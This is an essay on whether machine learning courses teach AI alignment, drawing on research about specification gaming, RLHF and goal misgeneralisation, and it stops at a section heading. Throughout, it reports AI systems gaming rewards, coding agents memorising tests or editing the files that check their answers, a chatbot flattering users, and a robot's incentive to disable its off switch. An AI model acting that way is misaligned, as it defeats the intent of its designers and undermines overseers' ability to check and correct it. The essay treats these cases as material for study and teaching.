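# Does machine learning education teach the need for alignment?

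## What teaching alignment would mean

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, rather than a flawed stand-in for it. It is needed because of how people build these systems. Engineers rarely spell out the behaviour they want. Instead, they pick a number that seems to track it and have a computer search for behaviour that makes the number large. Sometimes the search finds behaviour that nobody wanted.

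People learn machine learning from university degrees, textbooks, online courses, bootcamps (short, intensive courses aimed at a job) and employers. This training may or may not teach them that a system can pursue the wrong objective, that people must be able to check and correct it, and that making this possible takes deliberate work. Judging whether it does requires some idea of what such a lesson would contain and how it differs from lessons on fairness, reliability or security.

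### Training towards a number

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Instead of setting these by hand, the developer chooses an objective, which is a formula that scores the model's output, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the score. For a spam filter, the score might be the share of old emails it sorts correctly. Developers often train systems that act, such as robots, with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives points (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

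This procedure makes no reference to what the designer intended. A specification failure occurs when a system does well on its objective but the objective was not what people wanted. Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, is a specification failure in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. By 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 cases (*Specification gaming*). In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

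*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from training environments with loopholes, but treats the boundary as fuzzy. In one case of a flawed reward, a boat in a racing game got points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same ones. It also kept setting itself on fire, according to *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. An environment loophole let a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead, because the simulator's physics allowed it.

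Chatbots are harder still, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Developers therefore learn one from people's judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. Developers first take a model that only continues text and train it to answer questions, using examples of good answers. They then ask people which of two answers is better, and use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers also train chatbots on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

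The reward model is still a stand-in for the quality of the answers. Lambert describes training runs in which the reward keeps rising while quality peaks and then declines, for instance because long, confident prose scores well whether or not it helps. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that it applauded a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Direct human judgement can also be mistaken. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated hand, meant to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the person judging it thought it had grasped the object.

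### The cleaning robot

A robot in a room with 10 units of dirt on the floor earns 1 point for every unit it collects. Under policy A, it collects all 10 units once, scores 10 points and leaves the room clean. Under policy B, it collects the same 5 units 20 times, dumping them out between collections. It scores 5 × 20 = 100 points but leaves the room dirty, because it never collects the other 5 units.

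A student who has learned only that training should maximise the score must rank B above A, by ten to one. By that standard nothing has gone wrong, because the algorithm works and the reward curve slopes upward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for someone developing learning algorithms, this sort of behaviour is a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to meet a stated objective. It is a fault only for someone who wants a clean room, and a course on algorithms can quite naturally never mention such a person.

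Russell and Norvig (1995) gave this example in *Artificial Intelligence*, warning that an agent scored on the dirt it cleans up is bound to bring in a fresh load every morning. They added that people care about how clean the floor is, which is harder to measure than the weight of dirt.

B is easy to confuse with overfitting, which machine learning students meet early. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples and misses the pattern behind them, so it does well on the training data and badly on new data. The usual defence is to hold some data back and test on it, but that does not work against B. If the robot is put in 50 similar rooms it has never seen, B will score 100 in each and leave each one dirty. Lambert explains that in overfitting, the training and test scores measure the same task but diverge, whereas a model that over-optimises a stand-in does improve by the measure,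 but the measure "was never quite right". A course could therefore teach overfitting thoroughly without giving students a defence against B.

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure that falls between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as learning a goal that fits the training data but carries over wrongly to new data. A robot trained only in rooms with dirt by the door might learn to head for doors. Here the objective may be sound, and testing the robot in new rooms will expose the problem if someone thinks to include one with dirt far from the door.

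The designer could notice B's behavior and subtract 1 point for every unit dumped. If B ends with its last load on board, it has collected 100 units and dumped 95, so it scores 5 and loses to A's 10. The score now equals the net amount of dirt picked up, which is much closer to what the owner wants, but the robot could still raise it by fetching dirt from the next room. If the designer instead rewards a floor that looks clean, the robot can earn the reward by hiding the dirt.

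Osei (2026) built that last case in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot moved about a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and could either carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it. Its reward came from a sensor that counted the cells not showing dirt. After 500 practice episodes, the robot reached a sensor score of 23, one short of the maximum, but had delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then trained a robot with a penalty for covering dirt and for finishing while still carrying dirt. This robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four units of dirt.

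The penalty works because of a piece of bookkeeping that holds exactly in this small world:

rise in sensor score = dirt delivered + dirt covered or still on board

Penalising the last term therefore penalises the gap between the score and the goal. But Osei knew the tricks before writing the penalty. Osei also had to supply 20 demonstration runs of honest cleaning, since random exploration finds the rug far more easily than the bin, and used only one floor plan. The experiment demonstrates the problem clearly, but it is much weaker evidence for a general cure.

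Reward hacking also occurs in far stronger systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with no teammate's work to copy. That wording more or less amounts to saying that the tests are what counts, so 33% is not a rate for ordinary use. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The rate evidently varies with the model and the setting, but the argument for teaching alignment does not depend on it. As Krakovna and colleagues note, a strong optimiser may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss, so the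 objective needs more care as algorithms improve.

Oversight is the means by which people check, correct or stop an AI system. For the cleaning robot, it could be an owner who inspects the room, an off switch, or a second measure of dirt that isn't part of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats reward hacking as both an everyday engineering problem and an alignment problem, recommends using a second measure, by logging performance on the real task separately from the training reward. Students who learn about bad objectives but not oversight will know that an objective can go wrong but have no way to notice when one does.

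### Alignment and its neighbours

Course titles are a poor guide to what courses teach about alignment, because the vocabulary is unsettled. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists "alignment", "control" and "trustworthiness" among the terms that different communities use in different senses.

AI safety, in the broad sense, is the study and prevention of harm from AI systems, whether it comes from misalignment, misuse, attacks or unreliability. Much alignment work falls under AI safety, but an aligned system is not necessarily safe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues this from safety engineering and even denies that alignment is part of safety. To Khlaaf, meeting the designer's intent is an ordinary system requirement, while safety concerns the harm a system can do even when it meets that intent. For example,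 a self-driving car should get into the correct lane for its turn, but the intention to turn does not include the safety requirement that the car stay in its lane if crossing would force another driver to brake or swerve hard. Even without Khlaaf's stricter definition, alignment does not guarantee safety, since a robot that cleans exactly as its owner wishes can still cause harm by blowing the dust into the neighbour's flat.

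Reliability means that a system performs its intended function consistently under the conditions it was designed for. A robot that stalls on ordinary carpet is unreliable. Policy B, by contrast, could run for years without a fault. Security means protection against deliberate attacks, such as a burglar taking over the robot's camera. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) would reserve "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for intentional harm, though they stress that an attack can cause an accident and that a safety flaw can give an attacker a way in. Bengio and colleagues include malicious misuse in their definition of safety. Two courses called "AI safety" might therefore have very little in common, and neither would have to spend much time on objectives.

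AI ethics is the study of values and social effects in AI, which in teaching usually means fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two research traditions that diagnose problems differently. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame the social system around the model and ask whose interests the objective served. Among the 6,442 papers it analyzed from twelve conferences, over 80% of collaborations were within one tradition. Still, accountability in ethics and oversight in safety both concern who supervises a system, and transparency overlaps with interpretability, the effort to understand a model's inner workings.

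The difference matters for judging a syllabus because two lectures on biased data may have the same title when only one of them covers specification failure. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and the lecturer shows that the model rejects qualified women because the company used to. This is worthwhile ethics teaching, but if the lecturer ends with "collect better data", the lecture hasn't covered wrong objectives. It covers specification failure if the lecturer goes on to ask why the model should predict whom the company hired, when the company wanted people who would do the job well.

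Any count of such teaching depends on where the counter draws these lines. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses a language model to sort research papers, classes social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper studies it mainly as a safety problem with highly capable AI. The paper acknowledges that one of the patterns it reports, that research on race is classed as ethics, is therefore "partly true by construction".

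### Four depths of coverage

A course or book can omit a topic, name it, explain it or have students practise it. This scale applies to each topic separately, since a course may explain reward hacking but never mention oversight.

| Depth | What the student meets | Sample question or exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing in the syllabus, readings or assignments | None |
| Named | The term, perhaps in a list of risks | What is the term for a system earning a high score by a route its designers did not intend? |
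| Explained | How the failure comes about, with at least one case | A robot earns 1 point per unit of dirt collected. Describe a policy that outscores honest cleaning. Why would a test in new rooms fail to expose it? |
| Practised | A task in which the student produces, detects or repairs the failure | Train the robot on its sensor score and log separately how much dirt reaches the bin. Change the reward to close the gap, then look for a new loophole. What evidence would make you stop the run? |

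Osei's grid would work almost unchanged for the last exercise, since it is small enough to run on a student's laptop. Students can also practise without programming. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate course in Japan that has no coding labs. For the midterm, teams pick a concrete failure, sketch how they would test for it, and propose one or two remedies. The suggested failures include reward misspecification and hallucination (confident false output), so teams that chose hallucination may only have heard reward misspecification explained, while those that chose reward misspecification practised working on it.

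Phan and colleagues also grade existing courses by how much technical safety practice they include. Their scale counts bias audits as well as attacks on models, so a top mark does not show whether a course discussed objectives. Such grading is rough even with access to the course pages. For example, they credit a Princeton seminar with coding projects that replicate safety papers, but mark its technical practice "Limited".

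Whether a course is required matters as much as its depth. An elective in which thirty people practise finding reward hacks mostly reaches students who already cared enough to sign up, while a required course that explains the idea in twenty minutes reaches everyone who takes the degree.

Grading is also limited to what courses make public. A term on a syllabus is evidence only that the lecturer named the topic, unless the slides or assignments show more. "Absent" means absent from the published material, and a lecturer may well have told the story of the boat on fire without writing it down.

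## The view that training leaves out a central problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author with Peter Norvig of the field's standard textbook, makes the fullest case that training omits alignment. He argues that the field teaches people to optimise an objective they are given, that real objectives are nearly always incomplete, and that a better optimiser does more damage with an incomplete objective. If he is right, people who build optimisers need to understand this to be competent, whether or not they are interested in safety.

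### An objective from outside

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) pointed out that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all assume that the measure of success comes from outside. A person gives the machine an objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve that objective. Russell calls this the standard model, and told CNN (2023) that it has been AI's core notion of intelligence since the field began.

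In *The Future of AI*, the closing lecture of Berkeley's introductory AI course in spring 2021, Russell reviewed the topics of such a course and pointed out where each one assumes the objective is known. Search and planning start from a goal and a cost for every step. Supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, starts from a loss function, a formula for how bad each wrong answer is. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward. Lectures on these topics can be accurate and still begin after somebody has chosen the objective, and a student can pass the exam without ever choosing one.

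Assuming that the objective is known does no harm for some tasks. Russell and Norvig acknowledge in their fourth edition that chess and finding the shortest path come with an objective built in. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell keeps the standard model as a special case, for the unlikely event that people can state what they want completely and correctly. Critics complain that courses teach this special case as if it were the whole subject.

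In a later version of *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) uses a photo classifier to show what goes wrong, and says such programs are typically trained with a uniform loss, meaning that every mistake counts the same. Suppose a program gives a picture a 60% chance of showing a gorilla and a 40% chance of showing a person. If each mistake has a loss of 1, the label "gorilla" has an expected loss of 0.4 and "person" has 0.6, so the program picks "gorilla". If calling a person a gorilla has a loss of 1,000, the expected loss of "gorilla" rises to 400 and the same algorithm picks "person". Russell would also have the program treat the losses as uncertain, so that it answers "don't know" on risky pictures and asks people for feedback.

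That mistake is embarrassing and insulting, but a classifier can only attach labels. A system that can act has more ways to raise its score, and Russell told the Berkeley students that under the standard model a smarter AI means a worse outcome. His example was a social media company that tells its recommender system to maximise clicks, expecting it to learn what people like. The system can also get more clicks by changing people so that they become easier to predict, and a cruder recommender would be less able to do that. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), a Quanta Magazine interview, Russell said the most convincing reason to worry about human-level AI was that a system could be extremely good at optimising a function that "isn't quite right".

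### Is there anything to teach instead?

A lecturer might accept all this but reply that a course needs theorems and exercises, not just a warning. Russell's slides include such material, and the simplest example is about oversight.

A robot has a plan, and a person has an off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting, since the person can only get in the way, so it has an incentive to disable the switch. Now suppose the robot is unsure what the person wants, and puts a 60% chance on the plan being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance on −10. The expected values are:

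- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is the better choice because the person lets the good plan go ahead and stops the bad one. Russell states a general theorem that a robot uncertain in this way has a positive incentive to let a person switch it off.

The result depends heavily on the person's judgement. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot does better to act at once. Russell lists irrational and inconsistent humans among the problems still open, and conceded in a 2024 talk that nobody can yet buy a machine built this way to replace ChatGPT. Courses could cover the idea in a lecture and a problem set, but there is no finished method for graduates to use at work. This weakens the case for replacing the standard model in courses, but students could still learn where that model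 fails.

### Bridges that don't fall down

In the 2017 slides, Russell also compares AI with civil engineering. He asks whether the field of AI could change how it defines itself, and observes that a civil engineer says "I design bridges", not "I design bridges that don't fall down". Staying up is part of what civil engineers mean by a bridge. Most people would consider a bridge design degree bad if it taught students to make bridges long and cheap but covered keeping them up only in an elective.

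Russell had made a similar point in 2014. He wanted alignment to be as intrinsic to AI as containment is to fusion research, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, a summary by the Cambridge research centre CSER. The Berkeley lecture ended with a similar claim, "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics', it's AI". In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it suggests that one group delivers the system and another has to tame it, as if an alien spaceship had landed. On this view, a university that adds an excellent safety elective has not solved the problem, and may even have reinforced the idea that safety is a speciality.

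Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used bridges to make a different point, that AI systems are released without enough testing. *Why They're Worried* (2023), which draws on interviews with signatories of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, reports his remark that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build it and let the public try it. But a field could test its systems thoroughly before release and still test them against the wrong objective.

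The comparison with bridge building is limited because a bridge's safety depends on more than its engineers' education. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) notes that computing, unlike civil engineering, has no widely accepted model in which a professional is explicitly accountable for the work. A graduate who knows that an objective is wrong may lack the authority to delay a launch. The paper suggests formal verification, which uses machine-checked proofs to establish that code meets its specification. This is useful for catching bugs, but it repeats the standard model's assumption that the specification is right. A cleaning robot told to collect as much dirt as possible can meet its specification by dumping dirt and collecting it again.

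### Two other calls for teaching

People can want the subject taught without accepting Russell's theory. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, written for prospective students in 2025, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gave more practical reasons for starting a course. He wrote that AI may well change the world profoundly within years or decades, and that informed people predict anything from utopia to catastrophe. He wanted students to learn the technical side of reaching the good outcomes and avoiding the worst ones.

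Barak stressed measurement and scale. In AI, people have repeatedly made progress on an objective once they could measure it, but safety is hard to measure because it can depend on worst-case behaviour and on "cheating" that is hard to define. Because AI systems keep growing, Barak also wanted students to ask whether each problem and remedy gets better or worse with size. According to notes by three students, Chooi, Siwek and Wang, the first lecture extrapolated a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. If the trend held for four more years, AI systems would consistently finish work that takes people months.

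Barak also had a personal motive, and wrote in *Call for suggestions* of liking to learn something from every course. Barak is a member of OpenAI's alignment team as well, a possible conflict of interest that Barak (2025) discussed in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*. But the larger difference from Russell is that Barak's reasons prove less. If AI may transform the world and nobody can measure its safety well, universities should train people to work on that problem, but it doesn't follow that every machine learning student should be one of them. Barak did not claim that it does, and limited the course with an enrolment cap and an entry assignment.

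An earlier, broader recommendation appears in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), which reports the results of a planning exercise by the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The roadmap recommended that AI curricula at all levels, from school to postgraduate study, include as a significant part ethical issues "including safety, privacy, control, reliability, trust". It also recommended teaching these issues throughout computer science instead of in separate courses.

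Gil and Selman's advice is close to Russell's on where AI safety should be taught, but less close on what should be taught. They describe AI safety as systems engineering for reliable operation, robustness, monitoring and control. This description covers much of oversight but does not mention wrong objectives, so a department could follow the advice and never show its students a system that works perfectly but pursues the wrong objective.

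### Every practitioner, or a few developers?

Few people who train in machine learning will build a frontier chatbot. Many will forecast sales or connect somebody else's model to a company database. If misaligned objectives are mainly a danger in the most capable systems, it might make sense to teach alignment thoroughly to a few hundred people at a handful of developers and not to everyone else.

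Russell replied in 2017 that even "subintelligent" systems need alignment once they work around people, and the photo classifier supports his claim. Anyone who trains a model chooses a loss function, even if only by accepting the default.

Newer evidence extends the point to people who don't train models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines how released models exploit flaws in the tasks users set. Five of its eight test settings involve no coding. A developer who writes instructions for an AI agent is specifying an objective, perhaps without realising it. A busy programmer could easily tell an agent that passing the visible tests is enough, as Vaid's instructions did.

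Small teams can also cause misalignment by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own examples. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises work in which training on low-stakes reward hacks led models to hack in new settings, and in some cases to behave harmfully in unrelated ones. Barak's entry assignment had applicants reproduce a related effect, in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. The assignment offered up to $40 towards computing costs, so such work does not require a large laboratory.

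*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that the big companies have not fixed reward hacking once for everybody, because each fix tends to bring new gaming along some dimension that nobody was monitoring. If they had, downstream developers could ignore the problem. The paper also quotes a former lead of the Qwen models, who warns that reward hacking becomes much more dangerous once a model has meaningful access to tools. But if the drop in cheating that Cawley reported continues, ordinary developers will meet the problem less often, though they may also be less ready for it.

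Together, the replies make a good case that most practitioners should be able to recognise a bad objective and check for its effects. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) makes the practical case well, arguing that engineers build guardrails, audit trails and oversight mechanisms, so the curriculum should teach them how. The replies do not show that everyone needs to know how to design a reward model. A research seminar would not suit everyone either. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant of Barak's course urges more universities to offer such a course, but doubts that this one would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and cared little about grades. For most students, an explained example and one exercise in a core course seem easier to justify.

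### Missing from courses, missing from heads?

Even a large gap in syllabuses might be harmless, because people learn much outside their courses. The best available check is a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various terms. The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

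| Term | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that outstrip their supervisors) | 58% | 63% |
| Logistic regression (a basic method of classification) | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% |

A third of the experts Field surveyed knew next to nothing about the alignment problem, which is a real gap, especially since only 2% knew as little about logistic regression. The true figure could well be higher, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and 9% of those who did were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship.

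The last row shows that more respondents were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimisation" than with the alignment problem, even though Field took the term from Stanford machine learning courses. The term means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples, which many practitioners do every day. People can evidently practise an idea without knowing its name, so some respondents who had never heard of scalable oversight may be good at noticing when a metric misleads them.

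Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and concluded that the discipline should start by laying clear conceptual foundations. This finding would support more teaching if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But the correlation fits the reverse explanation equally well, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

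Engineers may still learn the lesson at work, but an exchange in Russell's Berkeley slides suggests that they may learn it only after the public has used the system. The exchange is labelled "FB", which evidently refers to Facebook. The other speaker insists that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system with the wrong objective, and Russell offers clicks as an example. The speaker replies that the company stopped using clicks as its sole objective a couple of years ago. When Russell asks why, the speaker says it was the wrong objective.

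## Three opposing views, and where they disagree

People who doubt that machine learning courses need more alignment teaching do so for three different reasons. Some think ordinary courses already cover the substance of alignment under other names. Others would rather spend the class time on harms that AI systems cause now. A third group thinks employers and laws determine what engineers do, regardless of what they were taught.

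### Is it already in ordinary courses?

People who think machine learning education teaches the need for alignment can point to Stanford's CS229 course. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, his autumn 2020 slides for the course, Andrew Ng has students ask "Are you optimizing the right function?" and shows them how to find out.

Ng's example is a spam filter. Logistic regression misfiles 2% of legitimate email, which is too much. Another method misfiles only 0.01%, which is acceptable even though it lets more spam through, but the developer would rather use logistic regression because it needs less computing. Students compare the two methods on what matters, which is accuracy with extra weight on legitimate email, and on the objective that logistic regression is trained to maximise. If the other method also scores higher on that objective, the training procedure has failed to maximise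 it. If the other method does better only on weighted accuracy, the objective is wrong.

The same test works on the cleaning robot. Policy A leaves the room cleaner than policy B does but scores 10 to policy B's 100, so the fault is in the reward, not the learning algorithm. A student who remembered Ng's lecture could diagnose a specification failure without knowing the term.

However, the test requires a better performance to compare with the machine's. In an undated version of the slides, Ng applies it to a self-flying helicopter that visibly flies worse than a human pilot. The person judging the simulated hand thought it had grasped the object, and so would have had no reason to run the test. The test also doesn't help with work that no person does better than the machine.

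Ordinary teaching material also covers reward design. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls it a crucial part of the problem and leaves open whether a reward can capture everything people mean by goals. Practice seems cruder. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight research teams that explained how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars. All eight had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily, a method that deals only with faults the designer can see.

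Some academics go further and deny that alignment is a separate subject. Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, argues that the sensible part of alignment is a type of human-centered computing, a field that has studied for over 40 years who uses a technology, how to learn what they want and how stable those wants are. "Perhaps we don't need the word 'alignment' at all", Gilbert writes. This may be right, but it is an argument for requiring machine learning students to take human-centered computing, because otherwise they won't learn what the field has found.

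*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety research naturally extends older engineering safety practice. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that bypass their reward signal or resist correction. These group sizes don't show that teaching robustness covers most of the field, because the database search picked up AI papers that used any word beginning with "robust" and so was bound to find many about noise. The two papers that represent the third-largest group, "system misspecification", in the review are about making models forget data and retraining them quickly, although the group's name suggests alignment.

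### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

Robustness means staying reliable when conditions change. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists it separately from specification problems and describes it as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They distinguish goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal, from incompetence in those conditions.

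*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated agent that earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so the agent earned more reward by collecting every key. When keys outnumbered boxes, it went on skilfully collecting keys it could not use. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is still competent enough to do what people intended. The 2021 paper warns that such an agent might be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skill to reach very bad outcomes.

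The two failures need different remedies. Suppose a system plans by predicting the results of each action and then scoring the predictions. If it acts clumsily because its predictions are poor, improving them will help. But Ngo and colleagues point out that if the scoring is biased, better predictions can make things worse, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A student who knows only how to improve predictions could make this system more harmful.

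Newer evidence from coding agents supports both sides. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, such as one kind of database query. Hidden tests combined the features, as the written specification required. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew with the size of the task. It was at most 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, and reached 100 points on some with over 25,000 lines. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply memorised the test inputs.

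Held-out tests caught the problem here, as a defender of ordinary teaching would expect, but they did so because Zhao and colleagues wrote them to measure what the user wanted. The usual defence against overfitting would have been to hold back some of the visible tests. That would have caught the memorising compiler, but not an agent that built every feature separately and never made them work together.

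Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a weak model that cannot fit its features together may just be incompetent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) acknowledges that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) has a clearer case. It gave models mathematical puzzles and let them edit the file that tested their answers. Some models that could solve the puzzles honestly stopped doing so during training, because cheating earned a high reward for less effort. They already had the skill, so more training on mathematics would not have stopped the cheating.

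Better models may shrink the problem. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), larger models earned more of the stated reward and less of the true one. In *SpecBench*, however, the stronger models had smaller gaps, though the gaps never reached zero. One likely reason is that the *SpecBench* agents could read a description of what the user wanted, and the stronger ones understood it better.

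A course that covers reinforcement learning from human feedback might seem to cover alignment automatically. It depends on where the lecture stops. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture:

reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious appeal

Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller λ means harder optimisation. Suppose α is 0.5, polished writing has a spurious appeal of 1, and plain writing has a spurious appeal of 0.

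| Kind of answer | Chance it is acceptable | Reward | Share before training | Share at λ = 0.1 | Share at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and poor | 20% | 0.10 | 49% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Plain and good | 90% | 0.45 | 49% | 75.1% | 0.1% |
| Polished but mostly wrong | 30% | 0.65 | 2% | 22.6% | 99.9% |
| Acceptable answers overall | | | 54.5% | 74.8% | 30.1% |

Before training, 98% of the answers are plain, and the reward is higher for the good ones than for the poor ones, so the reward would look sound in most checks. Light training improves the chatbot, but heavy training makes it worse than it was at the start. A lecture that explains how to train on human feedback but leaves out the last column teaches an alignment technique without explaining why it can fail.

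Ordinary teaching covers more of the substance of alignment than Russell's account suggests, and Ng's test is a good example. But the usual lessons on generalisation don't cover a system that generalises well and still needs to be watched. Adding this case might take an hour or two.

### Present harms first

Adding even an hour or two of material means cutting something else. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, notes that many courses in the theory of computing have already cut topics that earlier generations taught. A lecturer who can free one session has a strong reason to spend it on the people AI systems already harm, such as job applicants and defendants whom a biased model has scored unfairly, rather than on harms that are only forecast.

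Ethics educators have plenty of other topics to teach. In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) call for courses that name specific harms, address historical inequities and involve affected communities. They drew up 20 criteria and had a language model apply them to 24 US syllabi. They do not criticize alignment, but a course that met all their criteria would have little room for it.

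Other critics do attack alignment, or at least the people associated with it. Gilbert writes that the term rose to prominence among "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters", and cites an essay by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with eugenics. Jessica Dai argues in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, that companies' need to make money from their models complicates alignment work, and she doubts that current approaches are well suited to averting catastrophe. If she is right, students who learn these approaches are mostly learning product development.

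Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take a milder view. They accept that existential risk deserves research, but worry that making it the main reason for AI safety excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who reject forecasts of existential catastrophe against safety measures in general. The same could easily happen in a lecture hall, where a student who thinks talk of extinction is silly may stop listening before the lecturer covers reward hacking.

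This is a good reason to leave extinction out of a first lecture on objectives. The lecture doesn't need it, because Policy B is a failure whatever anyone believes about superintelligence. Ngo and colleagues themselves describe the larger risks as hypotheses and urge caution about phenomena that nobody has yet cleanly observed, so a course can teach the observed failures as fact and the forecasts as disputed.

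The two concerns also often require the same skill. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, propose a curriculum that puts biased data, badly specified goals and failed oversight into one classification of failures. One of their cases is a model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors had given asthmatic patients more aggressive treatment, so more of them survived. A hospital using the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care. Whether the lecturer calls this a present harm or a specification failure, the student has to distinguish who died under the usual treatment from who is in danger without it.

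Weuts and colleagues describe a similar case in predictive policing, where a forecast of high crime brings more police to a neighbourhood, the police make more arrests, and the arrests seem to confirm the forecast. An ethics lecturer would discuss how this affects residents, while an alignment lecturer would point out that the system predicts arrests, although the city cares about crime, and that its output changes the data, much as Russell's recommender changes its users.

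Dougherty describes the shared skill in general terms: anyone who uses a classifier for hiring claims that hiring reduces to classification, and the reduction keeps only what the loss function measures. Values enter through the choice of that function. Dougherty suggests adding a short commentary to an existing exercise, in which students name one thing that a reduction leaves out, and argues that fifteen minutes of discussion after a proof does not displace the proof. Dougherty reports no trial of this proposal, but an exercise of that size could serve both causes.

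The overlap is limited. A face recognition system that picks out protesters exactly as the police chief wants is aligned with its user, and a better objective would make the surveillance worse. The pay of the people who label training data also has nothing to do with the loss function. Similarly, a problem set on the off switch teaches very little about discrimination. Lecturers have to choose among these topics.

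### Employers, incentives and law

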